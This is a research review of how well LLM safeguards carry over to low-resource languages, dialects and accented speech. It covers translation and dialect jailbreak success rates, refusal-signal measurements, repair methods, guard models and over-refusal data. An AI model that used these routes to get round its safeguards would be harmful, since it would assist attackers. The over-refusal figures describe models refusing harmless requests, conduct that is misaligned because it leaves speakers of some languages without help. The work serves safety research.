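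Gaikwad's comparison of the 9.3% with the 79% for GPT-4 doesn't support the paper's suggestion that two years of multilingual safety training may explain the drop. The 79% is the success rate for an attacker who gets four tries, one in each of four languages that Gaikwad didn't test. Besides English, only Bengali and Hindi appear in both studies. In Bengali, GPT-4 failed on 13.27% of requests and Llama on 10.7%, but in Hindi, GPT-4 failed on 6.54% and Llama on 9.3%. The studies also used different requests as well as different models, so these results are no evidence of much progress.

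### Who grades the answers

Few research teams have graders for ten languages, let alone 79, so most rely on an LLM judge or a cruder method. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. The program that counted refusals looked mainly for English apologies, so it could count a refusal in Yoruba as compliance. The English requests were also blunt, while most of the others were framed as stories, folklore or historical research, which can make a model less likely to refuse in any language. With only 14 requests per language, the size of the drop is very uncertain.

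Faruna also defines a score for the share of English refusals that a language loses:

1 − (refusal rate in the language ÷ refusal rate in English)

For Igala, this gives 1 − 35/90, or 0.61. The paper reports 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates, and its other three scores have the same error.

LLM judges do better than a list of phrases, but they can still distort the gap between languages. Wang and colleagues compared their judge with human graders on 4,000 responses in eight languages. For ChatGPT, the gap between English and the average of the other languages was 8.4 percentage points by the judge's grades and 6.2 by the humans', so the judge exaggerated it by about a third. For Llama 2, both sets of grades gave a gap of about 15 points. A judge that measures the gap accurately for one model may therefore distort it for another.

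Zhang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.2, against two coauthors, who agreed with it on whether a response was safe for 93% and 97% of 300 responses. When they replaced it with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the measured failure rate of GPT-4o mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. Three judges disagreed on 16% of the responses in Javanese and 9.5% in English. Disagreement on that scale can't account for the gap between English and Zulu in the 2023 test, but it could easily change the order of models or languages whose failure rates differ by a few points.

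### What a list of translated requests leaves out

Most of these tests use only harmful requests, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) also included harmless questions that sound dangerous. One of its two models refused harmful requests about equally well in all twelve languages, but it wrongly refused 6.4% of harmless questions in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other eleven. A test with only harmful requests would have missed this fairness gap. Attackers can't exploit it, but people who use the model in those eleven languages get worse service.

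Translated lists also include only the harms that someone thought of in the original language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, concludes that translated English tests represent culturally rooted harms poorly. One study it covers found that a model recommended toxic local products as safe when people asked in Hausa. A translated list of requests about bombs and burglary would not have revealed this. In the test with Nigerian Pidgin, cultural stereotyping was the harm most likely to get past the models, and such stereotypes depend on which groups live near each other.

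People who speak several languages often mix them in one sentence, which a clean translation doesn't imitate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists translation, mixed languages, dialects and transliteration as known weaknesses of safety training. The review cites a test in which mixing languages got past GPT-4's safeguards in up to 40% of cases. People in much of Africa normally talk this way, so a test that leaves out mixed languages probably overstates how well they are protected.

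## Experiments on why safeguards fail to carry over and what repairs cost

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. Test results alone can't distinguish the two, but a developer needs to know which happened, because a model that missed the harm has to learn something new about Swahili, while a much smaller correction might be enough if only the refusal failed.

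Researchers have looked for the cause in small models with public weights, which they can retrain and examine internally. Several teams have also tried repairs. A good repair would stop outsiders from using Swahili to get past the safeguards, while the model still answered Swahili speakers' harmless questions and performed no worse in English.

### Safety training in low-resource languages

The obvious remedy is safety training in the languages where safeguards fail. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tried this on Llama 2, a small Meta model, starting from a version with no safety training. They machine-translated a public collection of English requests, each with a better and a worse answer, into four other high-resource languages and five low-resource ones, including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. They trained one version of the model to imitate the better answers. Another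 version also went through reinforcement learning, in which a second program, trained on people's preferences, scored answers the model wrote. For comparison, they tested Meta's own chat version of Llama 2.

The table gives the share of harmful answers among those that were relevant to the request.

| Safety training | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 80.4% |
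| Imitating better answers | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Without safety training, the model was almost equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages. Safety training created most of the gap by helping the high-resource group more, as mismatched generalisation predicts. But the low-resource languages gained less even though the training included them. When the researchers trained on a single language at a time, a high-resource language improved only the high-resource group, and a low-resource language improved neither. They concluded that pretraining had included too little Hausa or Igbo for later safety training to work.

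That conclusion now looks too strong. The Hausa examples were machine-translated, and the model may have learned little from them because the translations were poor. The results for low-resource languages also rest on few answers, since the two retrained models gave relevant responses to only about a quarter of the requests in those languages. By 2025, another team had achieved much larger improvements in Swahili and Bengali with machine-translated examples and a different training method.

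### How researchers measure a refusal signal

A language model represents each piece of a request as a list of several thousand numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. Researchers can record the list at the end of a request. If they do this for many harmful and many harmless requests and average each set, the difference between the averages gives a direction:

v = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

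A new request's harmfulness score is how far it lies along this direction. If the model refuses only when the score is high enough, it will refuse few requests in a language where all the scores are too low, even if harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones.

A 2024 study by Andy Arditi and others, which later researchers built on, found that suppressing such a direction makes a model refuse less, and strengthening it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. Researchers therefore treat the score as a refusal signal. Without this evidence, the score could reflect only a difference in topic or wording that has no effect on what the model does.

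### Does the signal survive in other languages?

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) looked for the signal in 23 languages and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they were still refusing selectively.

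The researchers derived the direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. They calculated how often a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was above 85% in most languages and well above 50% in every language. In several languages, the model refused few harmful requests even though the scores separated them well from harmless ones.

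However, harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, the models refused more of these requests, but the low-resource languages needed a larger increase than the others. Aziz and colleagues concluded that the models usually detect the harm but fail to act on it.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a bleaker result for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They calculated one direction from English requests and another from requests in each African language, and measured how much of the English direction the other one contained:

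retained share = (v_English · v_language) / (v_English · v_English) × 100%

The dot denotes a product that is large when two directions agree, zero when they are unrelated and negative when they are opposite. A language that used the full English signal would retain 100%. The paper gives detailed figures for 12 combinations of language and model. The retained share was below 10% in 11 of them, including 6 where it was negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%.

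Native speakers had written a second version of each harmful request with local references and phrasing. Using this version instead of the literal translation changed the retained share by at most about three percentage points, so unfamiliar cultural references can't be the main reason for the loss. Oppong and colleagues also think the models often understand a request without connecting it to refusal. In one example, a model from the French company Mistral gave a coherent Swahili answer to a harmful request.

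### Whether the two findings conflict

Both can be true if the retained share is small but positive. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 6. The averages below are invented, and individual scores stay close to them.

| | English | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of harmful requests | 10 | 2 |
| Average score of harmless requests | 0 | 1 |

The difference is 10 in English and 1 in the small language, so the retained share is 10%. The scores still separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in the small language, but the model refuses none of the harmful ones because their scores are all below the threshold of 6. A developer could correct this by setting a lower threshold for that language.

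A negative share, by contrast, means that harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones, so the English signal would tend to sort them the wrong way round. Oppong and colleagues found negative shares for literal translations into Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5. Aziz and colleagues tested both languages in a model of the same family and found that the scores sorted requests correctly far more often than chance, so the findings conflict on these two languages.

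The two teams measured the signal at nearly the same depth in Qwen2.5, so the choice of layer probably doesn't explain why their results differ. One team derived its direction from English alone, while the other used ten languages, which may give a more general signal. The teams also used different requests. Each direction is the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests, so it could be distorted if the two sets differ in topic or style. Running both measurements on the same requests would show which explanation is right.

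For now, Aziz and colleagues have the better evidence, because they changed the signal and saw refusals change with it, while Oppong and colleagues describe their own evidence as correlational. Oppong and colleagues also warn that the models break Amharic words into many small fragments, which probably distorts the measurements independently of any safety behavior. Qwen2.5 often produced corrupted Amharic script, so its failures in Amharic partly reflect an inability to use the language.

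If a usable signal is present, a few examples in the neglected language might be enough to adjust the threshold. If the English signal is absent, adjusting the threshold won't help, and the model needs training that connects harmful requests in that language to refusal. Some models may need both. In 67.8% of the cases where Qwen2.5 still failed to refuse a harmful request after Aziz and colleagues applied their repair, the repair had correctly classified the request as harmful and strengthened the signal. For Gemma 2 the figure was only 6.3%, and nearly all the other failures were requests that the repair had misclassified as harmless.

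### Adjusting the signal

The repair adds a small classifier, called a gate, to the model. The gate learns to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in ten high-resource languages, and then 32 examples of each kind in the neglected language help set its threshold. If the gate labels a request harmful, it strengthens the model's refusal signal; otherwise it suppresses the signal. The model needs no retraining, and its answers take 0.7% to 2.2% longer.

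The researchers judged the repair by *selectivity*, the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless requests refused. A perfect model scores 100, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. The table gives averages for six low-resource languages.

| Model | No repair | Gate without examples in the language | Gate with examples in the language |
|---|---|---|---|
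| Qwen2.5 | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

For Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, most of the improvement came without any examples in the low-resource language. Llama 3.1 got worse without them, so a developer who left them out could weaken protection for the people the repair was meant to help.

With the examples, the average refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless ones. In Swahili, the examples came close to a good repair for Gemma 2, whose refusal rate rose from 86.2% to 96.7% for harmful requests and from 1.0% to 3.6% for harmless ones. Sinhala speakers using Qwen2.5 would have many more harmless requests refused. The model's refusal rate in Sinhala rose from 41.4% to 74.7% for harmful requests, but also from 11.6% to 25.6% for harmless ones.

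### Borrowing the preference for safe answers

Other repairs retrain the model. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, took as their standard the strength of the model's preference for a safe answer in English. For a harmful request with one safe and one unsafe answer, they defined the *reward gap* as

gap = average log-probability per token of the safe answer − the same average for the unsafe answer

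In Llama 3.1, the gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili on a logarithmic scale. This means that a typical token (a word or part of a word) in the safe answer was 4.9 times as probable as one in the unsafe answer in English, but only 1.05 times as probable in Swahili. In a small test, attacks succeeded on 9% of the requests in English and 57% in Swahili.

The method trains the model to minimise the squared difference between the gap in English and the gap in every other language for the same request. A second term penalises changes to the model's internal representation of English requests, so that its performance in English doesn't deteriorate. The researchers used only 100 examples, translated into six other languages with Google Translate.

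The table below shows attack success rates against Llama 3.1 on the human-translated MultiJail requests. Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant answers as successful attacks. The middle column shows the results of training on the same examples with DPO, a standard method that trains a model to prefer the better of two answers.

| Language | Before training | Standard method | Reward-gap training |
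|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.60% | 6.35% | 2.22% |
| Korean | 52.38% | 15.87% | 4.76% |
| Bengali | 49.52% | 22.86% | 12.38% |
| Swahili | 37.78% | 37.14% | 10.79% |

The standard method barely lowered the attack success rate in Swahili, much as Shen and colleagues had found for low-resource languages in general. Reward-gap training used the same translations and cut the Swahili rate by more than two thirds. So the scarcity of good data was not the only obstacle, and pretraining had given Llama 3.1 enough Swahili for safety training to work. Safety in English also improved. Scores in general knowledge, mathematics and conversation stayed about the same or rose, though the average knowledge score in the other languages fell slightly, from 45.35% to 44.67%. Gemma 2 had less room to improve. Its average attack success rate fell from 10.95% to 6.77%, but the rate in Bengali was still 16.51%.

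The method depends on having a good standard. Using the Swahili gap instead of the English one raised the attack success rate in Swahili to 81.90%. In the translation experiments, some models had their weakest safeguards in English, so copying English could make their other languages less safe. A developer would first have to find out which language the model handles most safely. For Qwen2.5, Zhao and colleagues got better results with Chinese as the standard than with English.

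### A model that teaches itself

In May 2026, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, described a way to transfer safeguards without writing any example answers. The same model serves as teacher and student:

1. The student receives a harmful request in, say, Bengali.
2. The teacher receives the request in both Bengali and English, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. This makes it more likely to refuse.
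3. In the version described here, the student writes an answer. At each token, the training compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible next token.
4. The training then adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. It gives more weight to tokens on which the teacher is confident and the student disagrees, since these often decide whether the answer is a refusal.

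The teacher stays unchanged throughout. When the researchers let it change along with the student, both safety and general ability could collapse.

Training used requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and testing covered those four languages and six others. The attack success rates below are for Llama 3 on MultiJail.

| Language left out of training | Before training | Reward-gap training | Self-distillation |
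|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 22.54% | 7.62% | 1.27% |
| Vietnamese | 13.65% | 6.67% | 1.59% |
| Korean | 17.46% | 6.03% | 1.27% |
| Thai | 10.79% | 14.92% | 1.90% |
| Swahili | 69.52% | 14.92% | 4.13% |
| Javanese | 39.37% | 22.22% | 5.08% |

Self-distillation reduced the rate in all six languages, including the two with the least data. This matters because no developer is likely to collect safety examples in thousands of languages. Reward-gap training also carried over to most of the six, but it made answers in Thai less safe. Qin and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, so they had an interest in its outcome. Two other LLM judges graded the same answers and ranked the methods consistently with the original judge.

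The result for Qwen3 in Swahili is harder to interpret because the attack success rate counts *invalid*, or unusable, answers as well as unsafe ones. With a variant of the repair in which the teacher writes the training answers, the rate fell from 94.92% to 63.81%, but only 6.67% of the answers were unsafe and 57.14% were invalid. The repair closed most of the security gap, since an attacker would get little from the model in Swahili. It left the fairness gap because most of the model's Swahili answers were still unusable.

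Llama 3 kept its general ability. Its average score on a multilingual knowledge exam went from 48.17% to 48.16%, and its mathematics score rose from 56.04% to 58.11%. But when the teacher received ready-made refusals instead of the English request and instruction, the knowledge score fell to 18.58%.

Exams like these can't rule out a rise in false refusals, though. Questions about algebra or geography rarely sound dangerous, so a model could keep its score while refusing to tell a Javanese speaker how to dispose of old medicines safely.

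### Guard models

A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and add a *guard model*, a separate program that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. A guard can be small because it doesn't have to write in any language. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025), who work for the company Repello AI, built a guard for 100 languages with about half a billion parameters, using training data in only 13.

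The researchers began with a public language model already trained on text in 100 languages. They translated the same sentences into every language, averaged the model's internal representations for each language, and sorted the languages into eight groups by similarity. Then they chose one or two well-resourced languages from each group and trained the guard on safety examples translated into those languages. They hoped that training in Hindi, for example, would also help with Marathi and Sinhala.

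They scored the guard with F1, which combines the share of harmful items it catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On six translated test collections, the larger version of the guard averaged 86.3 out of 100 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in eleven low-resource languages left out of training. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared guards trained on Assamese or Sindhi with one trained on Hindi. The Hindi guard scored 83.91 in Assamese, compared with 84.65 for the Assamese guard, and 86.11 in Sindhi, compared with 85.59 for the Sindhi guard. So on translated tests, training in a related, well-resourced language worked about as well as training in the neglected language.

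CREST scores lower on tests that penalise false alarms. In MultiJail, every request counts as harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100. CREST scored 93.3. On XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them, such as how to "kill" a computer process, it scored 69.8. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection that reflects local norms and doesn't rely on translation, the larger version of CREST scored only 56.8. A guard can therefore detect translated harmful requests in many languages and still misclassify what speakers of those languages actually say.

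*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tried to correct this with data for ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. An AI model wrote scenarios set in the countries where these languages are spoken, and native speakers judged whether the scenarios were realistic. The model then wrote two safe and two unsafe requests for each scenario. Because both kinds share a setting, a guard can't succeed by flagging every mention of a sensitive local topic. Software translated the requests, and native speakers checked the translations.

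Nearly half of the existing guard models scored 53.1 or lower when sorting these requests into safe and unsafe, where random guessing would score about 50. The guards that Azime and colleagues trained on their own data were competitive with models up to 30 times larger.

As in the earlier test in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, when models failed to help with an unsafe request, it was often because their answer was too poor to be useful. The team trained programs to tell such answers from real refusals in African languages, and these programs performed 43.9% better on average than existing ones.

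### When a lower attack success rate makes things worse

Aziz and colleagues compared their gate with AdaSteer, an earlier method that also adjusts a model's internal signals, using the same training examples for both. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 in Burmese, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests.

| | Harmful requests not refused | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused | False refusal rate |
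|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 342 | 59.8% | 40 | 8.0% |
| AdaSteer | 50 | 8.7% | 461 | 92.2% |
| Gate | 305 | 53.3% | 36 | 7.2% |

AdaSteer cut the attack success rate by 85%, and a developer who looked only at that measure would choose it. But the model then refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones, so it was no longer distinguishing between them. Using AdaSteer would close one route for attackers, but people who depend on Burmese would lose the use of the model, because it would nearly always refuse even a request for help with a job application.

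With the gate, the model remained useful but failed to refuse more than half of the harmful requests, so the gate provided little protection. None of these options solves the problem for Llama 3.1 in Burmese. AdaSteer's result also depended heavily on the training data. With the data its developers had used, the false refusal rate was 17.4%.

### Who pays for safety training

False refusals are the most visible side effect of safety training, but the training may also make a model answer harmless questions more vaguely. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, August 2026) examined whether this effect is greater for speakers of some languages.

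The researchers compared each of four models with a version of itself whose tendency to refuse had been disabled, using the same question in the same language. They compared answers within a language because a model may write worse answers in Thai than in English for reasons unrelated to refusal. They chose 300 harmless questions that sound dangerous and translated them from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. An LLM judge decided which of the two answers was more helpful. The *safety cost* is the percentage of comparisons won by the version with refusals disabled, with ties counting half.

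Google's Gemma 3 had a safety cost of 17.5% in English and 38.6% in Thai. The table first gives the average difference between the five other languages and English for all pairs of answers. It then gives the same average for only pairs of similar length, because a judge may favour longer answers.

| Model | Extra cost outside English, all pairs | Similar length only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | +19.3 points | +13.3 points |
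| Qwen2.5 | +10.9 points | +8.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 | +0.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Qwen3 | −10.3 points | −5.9 points |

Non-English users bear a higher cost with only two of the four models, although Yoon and colleagues write that they "consistently" do. For Llama 3.3 there was almost no difference on average, and for Qwen3 the cost was higher in English.

The size of the difference for Gemma 3 is also uncertain. A cost below 50% means that the judge preferred the normal model more than half the time, so even Thai speakers were, on balance, no worse off with it than with refusals disabled. Disabling refusals can also damage a model in other ways, and the damage may differ by language. The altered Gemma 3's answers were about 30% shorter than the normal model's in English but nearly the same length in the other languages. The shorter answers would make the altered version lose more often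 in English and exaggerate the gap. Gemma 3 also had a gap of 6.2 points on ordinary questions that don't sound dangerous, which safety training can't easily explain. Qwen2.5 had no such gap on ordinary questions, so its result is cleaner evidence that safety training can disadvantage some speakers more than others.

The count of false refusals doesn't depend on a judge's taste in answers. On the hardest hundred questions, the normal models refused these shares:

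| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22% | 12% | 10% |
| Chinese | 37% | 25% | 10% |
| Vietnamese | 53% | 26% | 19% |
| Arabic | 46% | 25% | 14% |
| Korean | 33% | 25% | 11% |
| Thai | 41% | 16% | 7% |

Gemma 3 refused more than twice as many harmless questions in Vietnamese as in English, a difference too large to be chance with a hundred questions. The differences were much smaller on the two easier sets, so most users would notice the gap only when they asked about sensitive subjects such as drugs, weapons or abuse, where a refusal can do real harm.

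Yoon and colleagues argue that many languages suffer a double penalty of weaker protection and a higher cost. For Gemma 3, the evidence of weaker protection is limited. Safety training reduced unsafe answers to the 315 MultiJail requests by less in four languages than in English, but the difference was only 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, or three to seven requests. They attribute Qwen3's low cost outside English to safeguards failing to engage there, but their figures also offer little support for this. Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of requests in both English and Thai and to 3.5% in Chinese. Only Korean, at 10.2%, was clearly worse than English.

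Finally, Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model from the same starting point. Both learned from the same 60,000 multilingual examples, plus 20,000 more ordinary examples in one case and 20,000 examples of English safety training in the other. This time the safety cost was highest in English, at 57.9%, against an average of 41.6% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The safety cost therefore depends on how developers train the model, and isn't inevitably higher in languages with less data. But Yoon and colleagues believe the English safety training hardly took effect in the other four languages, in which case the lower cost there is no advantage.

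## Experiments with dialects, accents and rare subjects

A company that tests its chatbot in English or Arabic may overlook dialects. Its safety training may include very little text written the way many people in Atlanta, Singapore and Casablanca write. If mismatched generalisation also applies to dialects, a harmful request in dialect should get past the safeguards more often than the same request in the standard language. In most direct comparisons, it gets past them only slightly more often or no more often, though a few models have clear gaps. The evidence that AI systems treat dialect speakers worse is much stronger than the evidence that outsiders could use a dialect to get past the safeguards.

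### How reward models score African American English

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 *reward models*, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers took 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer, and used fixed rules of grammar and spelling to rewrite both the requests and the answers in African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. A reward model got a pair right if it scored the better answer higher.

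All 17 reward models were less accurate on the text rewritten in African American English, by four percentage points on average and seven at most, and the drop was statistically reliable for 12 of them. When a user asked for a partner's phone PIN, one model scored the refusal higher in standard English but the answer that revealed the PIN higher in African American English. Another model made the opposite kind of error when a user asked where to have a sick dog put down. It scored a sympathetic answer higher in standard English but a flat refusal higher in African American English.

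The reward models also generally scored the rewritten answers lower, even when the request was in the dialect. This result is less certain because rewriting by rule can produce awkward sentences. On 2,365 texts that people wrote themselves, mostly tweets, six reward models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the dialect version higher and two showed no reliable difference. But the tweets weren't answers, so this test doesn't match how developers use reward models either.

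*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models on more than 17,000 real tweets. All six favoured a continuation in standard English, even when the text began in African American English. When the models labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral, they gave the dialect and standard versions different labels in 15% to 53% of pairs, although small changes of meaning in translation probably caused some of the differences.

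Models also perform worse in African American English, but they remain capable. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, gave seven models exam questions in both standard and African American English. Accuracy in the dialect was lower by an average of 11 points in social science, 10 in the humanities and 7 in science and mathematics. GPT-4 still answered 71% of the social science questions correctly in the dialect, compared with 85% in standard English. An attacker who found a weak safeguard in the dialect would therefore get nearly the model's full ability.

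### Could a biased reward model weaken a safeguard?

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the chatbot responds to a harmful request once with a refusal and once with detailed help. Training favours the refusal only if

score(refusal) − score(help) > 0

A reward model that took two points off everything in African American English would not change the difference in score between two answers in that dialect. The chatbot would learn to reply in standard English, which is unfair to people who would rather it didn't, but it would not learn to comply with harmful requests. The safeguard is at risk only when the dialect changes which answer scores higher, as with the phone PIN. If a reward model's accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, 24 comparisons in a hundred, instead of 20, push the chatbot the wrong way.

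Nobody appears to have shown that this bias makes a finished chatbot less safe. Mire and colleagues suggested that safety might suffer, but they did not train a chatbot on the biased scores. Their average drop of four points combines safety with ordinary helpfulness, so the drop for harmful requests alone could be smaller or larger. A convincing test would be to train two copies of a chatbot, one with a reward model corrected for the dialect, and compare how often each refuses harmful requests in African American English.

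Such a test might show that the reward model's bias hardly matters. The same researchers found little African American English in the datasets developers use to train reward models. If the requests used to train the chatbot contain just as little, the reward model will seldom score the dialect, and the safeguard will depend on how well refusals learned in standard English carry over to it.

### Safety training in Singlish

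Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore, has absorbed words and grammar from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model respond more safely in Singlish. They started from SEA-Lion, a version of Meta's Llama 3 adapted to Southeast Asian languages but without explicit safety training. They tested it with 12,500 harmful and 12,500 harmless requests built around posts from Singaporean online forums. SEA-Lion gave toxic replies to half of the harmful requests and refused fewer than a tenth of them.

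The researchers then trained the model on 25,000 examples, half of them harmless. In the first stage, the model imitated good answers, including refusals that GPT-4o had written. The second stage used KTO, which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer. DPO, which needs pairs of answers, could use only the harmful requests, because the harmless ones had a single answer each.

| Training | Toxic replies to harmful requests | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
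|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Imitation | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| Imitation, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Imitation, then KTO on harmful requests only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| DPO only | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. The last column matters most to Singlish speakers, because a model trained only on harmful requests in its second stage refused nearly a third of harmless ones. The two models in the table that are worst for everyday use would rank as the safest if judged only by toxicity.

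In the third row, the shares of toxic and refused replies add up to 108.3%, so at least 8.3% of the replies counted as both. Perhaps the toxicity grader marked refusals as toxic when they repeated offensive words, or the program that detected refusals counted some replies that weren't refusals. The paper's summary reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is an 83% reduction.

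Lim and colleagues showed that a developer can teach a model to refuse in a creole, using text that its speakers wrote, with little loss of its other abilities. Average scores on general tests fell by about 3%. They did not measure a gap between Singlish and standard English, because they didn't put the same requests to SEA-Lion in standard English. Without explicit safety training, the model might have done just as badly in both.

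### The same request in two varieties

Arabic offers a better comparison. Its speakers write formally in Modern Standard Arabic, but in everyday life they talk, and often type, in regional dialects. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) put 8,270 harmful requests into the standard language and five dialects: Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan. They tested three models built for Arabic and Qwen 3.8, a general multilingual model. The attack success rates below weight eleven categories of harm equally and count borderline answers as failures.

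| Model | Standard Arabic | Dialects | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 6.6% on average | −0.8 (± 0.9) |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.9% on average | +1.5 (± 1.1) |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 25.4% on average | +3.9 (± 1.2) |
| Qwen 3.8 | 1.3% | 3.4% to 5.9% | +2.0 to +4.6 |

Three of the four models were less safe in dialect than in standard Arabic. The fourth, ALLaM, was slightly safer in dialect, but this may be due to chance. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of dialect, since Karnak failed more often in standard Arabic than Fanar did in any dialect. Qwen had the largest relative gap, failing more than four times as often in its worst dialect as in standard Arabic.

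The averages hide large changes in single categories. Requests that would infringe copyright account for more than half of Qwen's increase. It failed on 3.0% of them in standard Arabic and on 17.5% to 33.1% in the dialects. For weapons of mass destruction, Karnak's failure rate rose from 42.9% to between 50.2% and 59.3%, while ALLaM's fell from 19.5% to between 7.4% and 14.3%. A developer who looked only at ALLaM's average would conclude that dialect made no difference, though its failure rate fell sharply for weapons and rose sharply for copyright. Karnak's result for weapons is the most worrying for people outside the Arab world, but its safeguard already fails 43% of the time in standard Arabic, so an attacker would hardly need a dialect.

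An AI model wrote the dialect versions, and native speakers checked a sample of 120 in Egyptian Arabic. If the translations stayed closer to standard Arabic than real messages do, the true gaps are larger. The grading is also uncertain. A second guard model also recorded more failures by Qwen in dialect, but a third showed smaller and less consistent differences. The third model's results are weak evidence because it flagged only 6.7% of the answers that human graders considered unsafe.

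Smaller tests of other varieties had similar results. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports attack success rates for eight open models in German and Swiss German. The rates differed by about two percentage points or less in six models, two of which were slightly safer in Swiss German. In the other two models, the rate was about six points higher in Swiss German. One of these was Olmo-32B, which failed on 3.9% of requests in German, 9.9% in Swiss German and 25.1% in Bengali. Even its dialect gap was much smaller than its gap between German and Bengali.

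In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, the six models tested refused 52% of requests for harmful instructions in both English and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole, and the attack success rate was 27% in both. For political manipulation, they refused 40% of requests in English and 32% in Pidgin.

### Separating the dialect from the attack

Some studies have reported very high success rates for attacks in unusual varieties of Chinese. Such attacks usually combine the dialect with other techniques, so a high rate doesn't show that the dialect is responsible. *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026) examined the components of one such attack separately. The experiment covered Shanghainese, Cantonese and classical Chinese, and varied the wording (English, Mandarin or the variety in question), whether the prompt included local cultural references,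 and whether it used an automated attack strategy. Xu tested each combination with the same 50 harmful requests on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

Without the attack strategy, the success rate was 0% to 8%, whatever the language. The two models together answered 4 of 200 requests in plain Shanghainese or Cantonese, 3 of 200 in the matching English runs and 6 of 200 in Mandarin. With the strategy, the rate was 98% to 100% everywhere, including in ordinary Mandarin and with all cultural references removed. The strategy accounted for nearly the whole effect. The dialect affected how many attempts an attack took, and attacks in Cantonese took the most.

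When every attack succeeds, a dialect can't raise the success rate, so the comparison can't rule out that a dialect would help a weaker strategy. The near-perfect rates also depended on how strictly the LLM judge graded. The plain results have neither problem, and they differ greatly from the 2023 results for Zulu, when translation alone got more than half of the requests through. One likely reason is that Shanghainese and Cantonese share much of their writing and vocabulary with Mandarin, which developers do cover.

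### Accented speech

*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that first transcribe speech into text from models that process the sound directly. In a system that transcribes first, an accent can do harm only by causing transcription errors, because the transcript contains no accent. A model that processes the sound directly could respond differently to the accent itself.

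*Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025) tested five speech models with 520 harmful requests in computer-generated voices. The attack success rate was 2.0% with an American voice and averaged about 2.5% with voices trained on the English of countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and Singapore. But the average rose to 11.4% when voices built for other languages, such as Japanese or Arabic, read out the English text.

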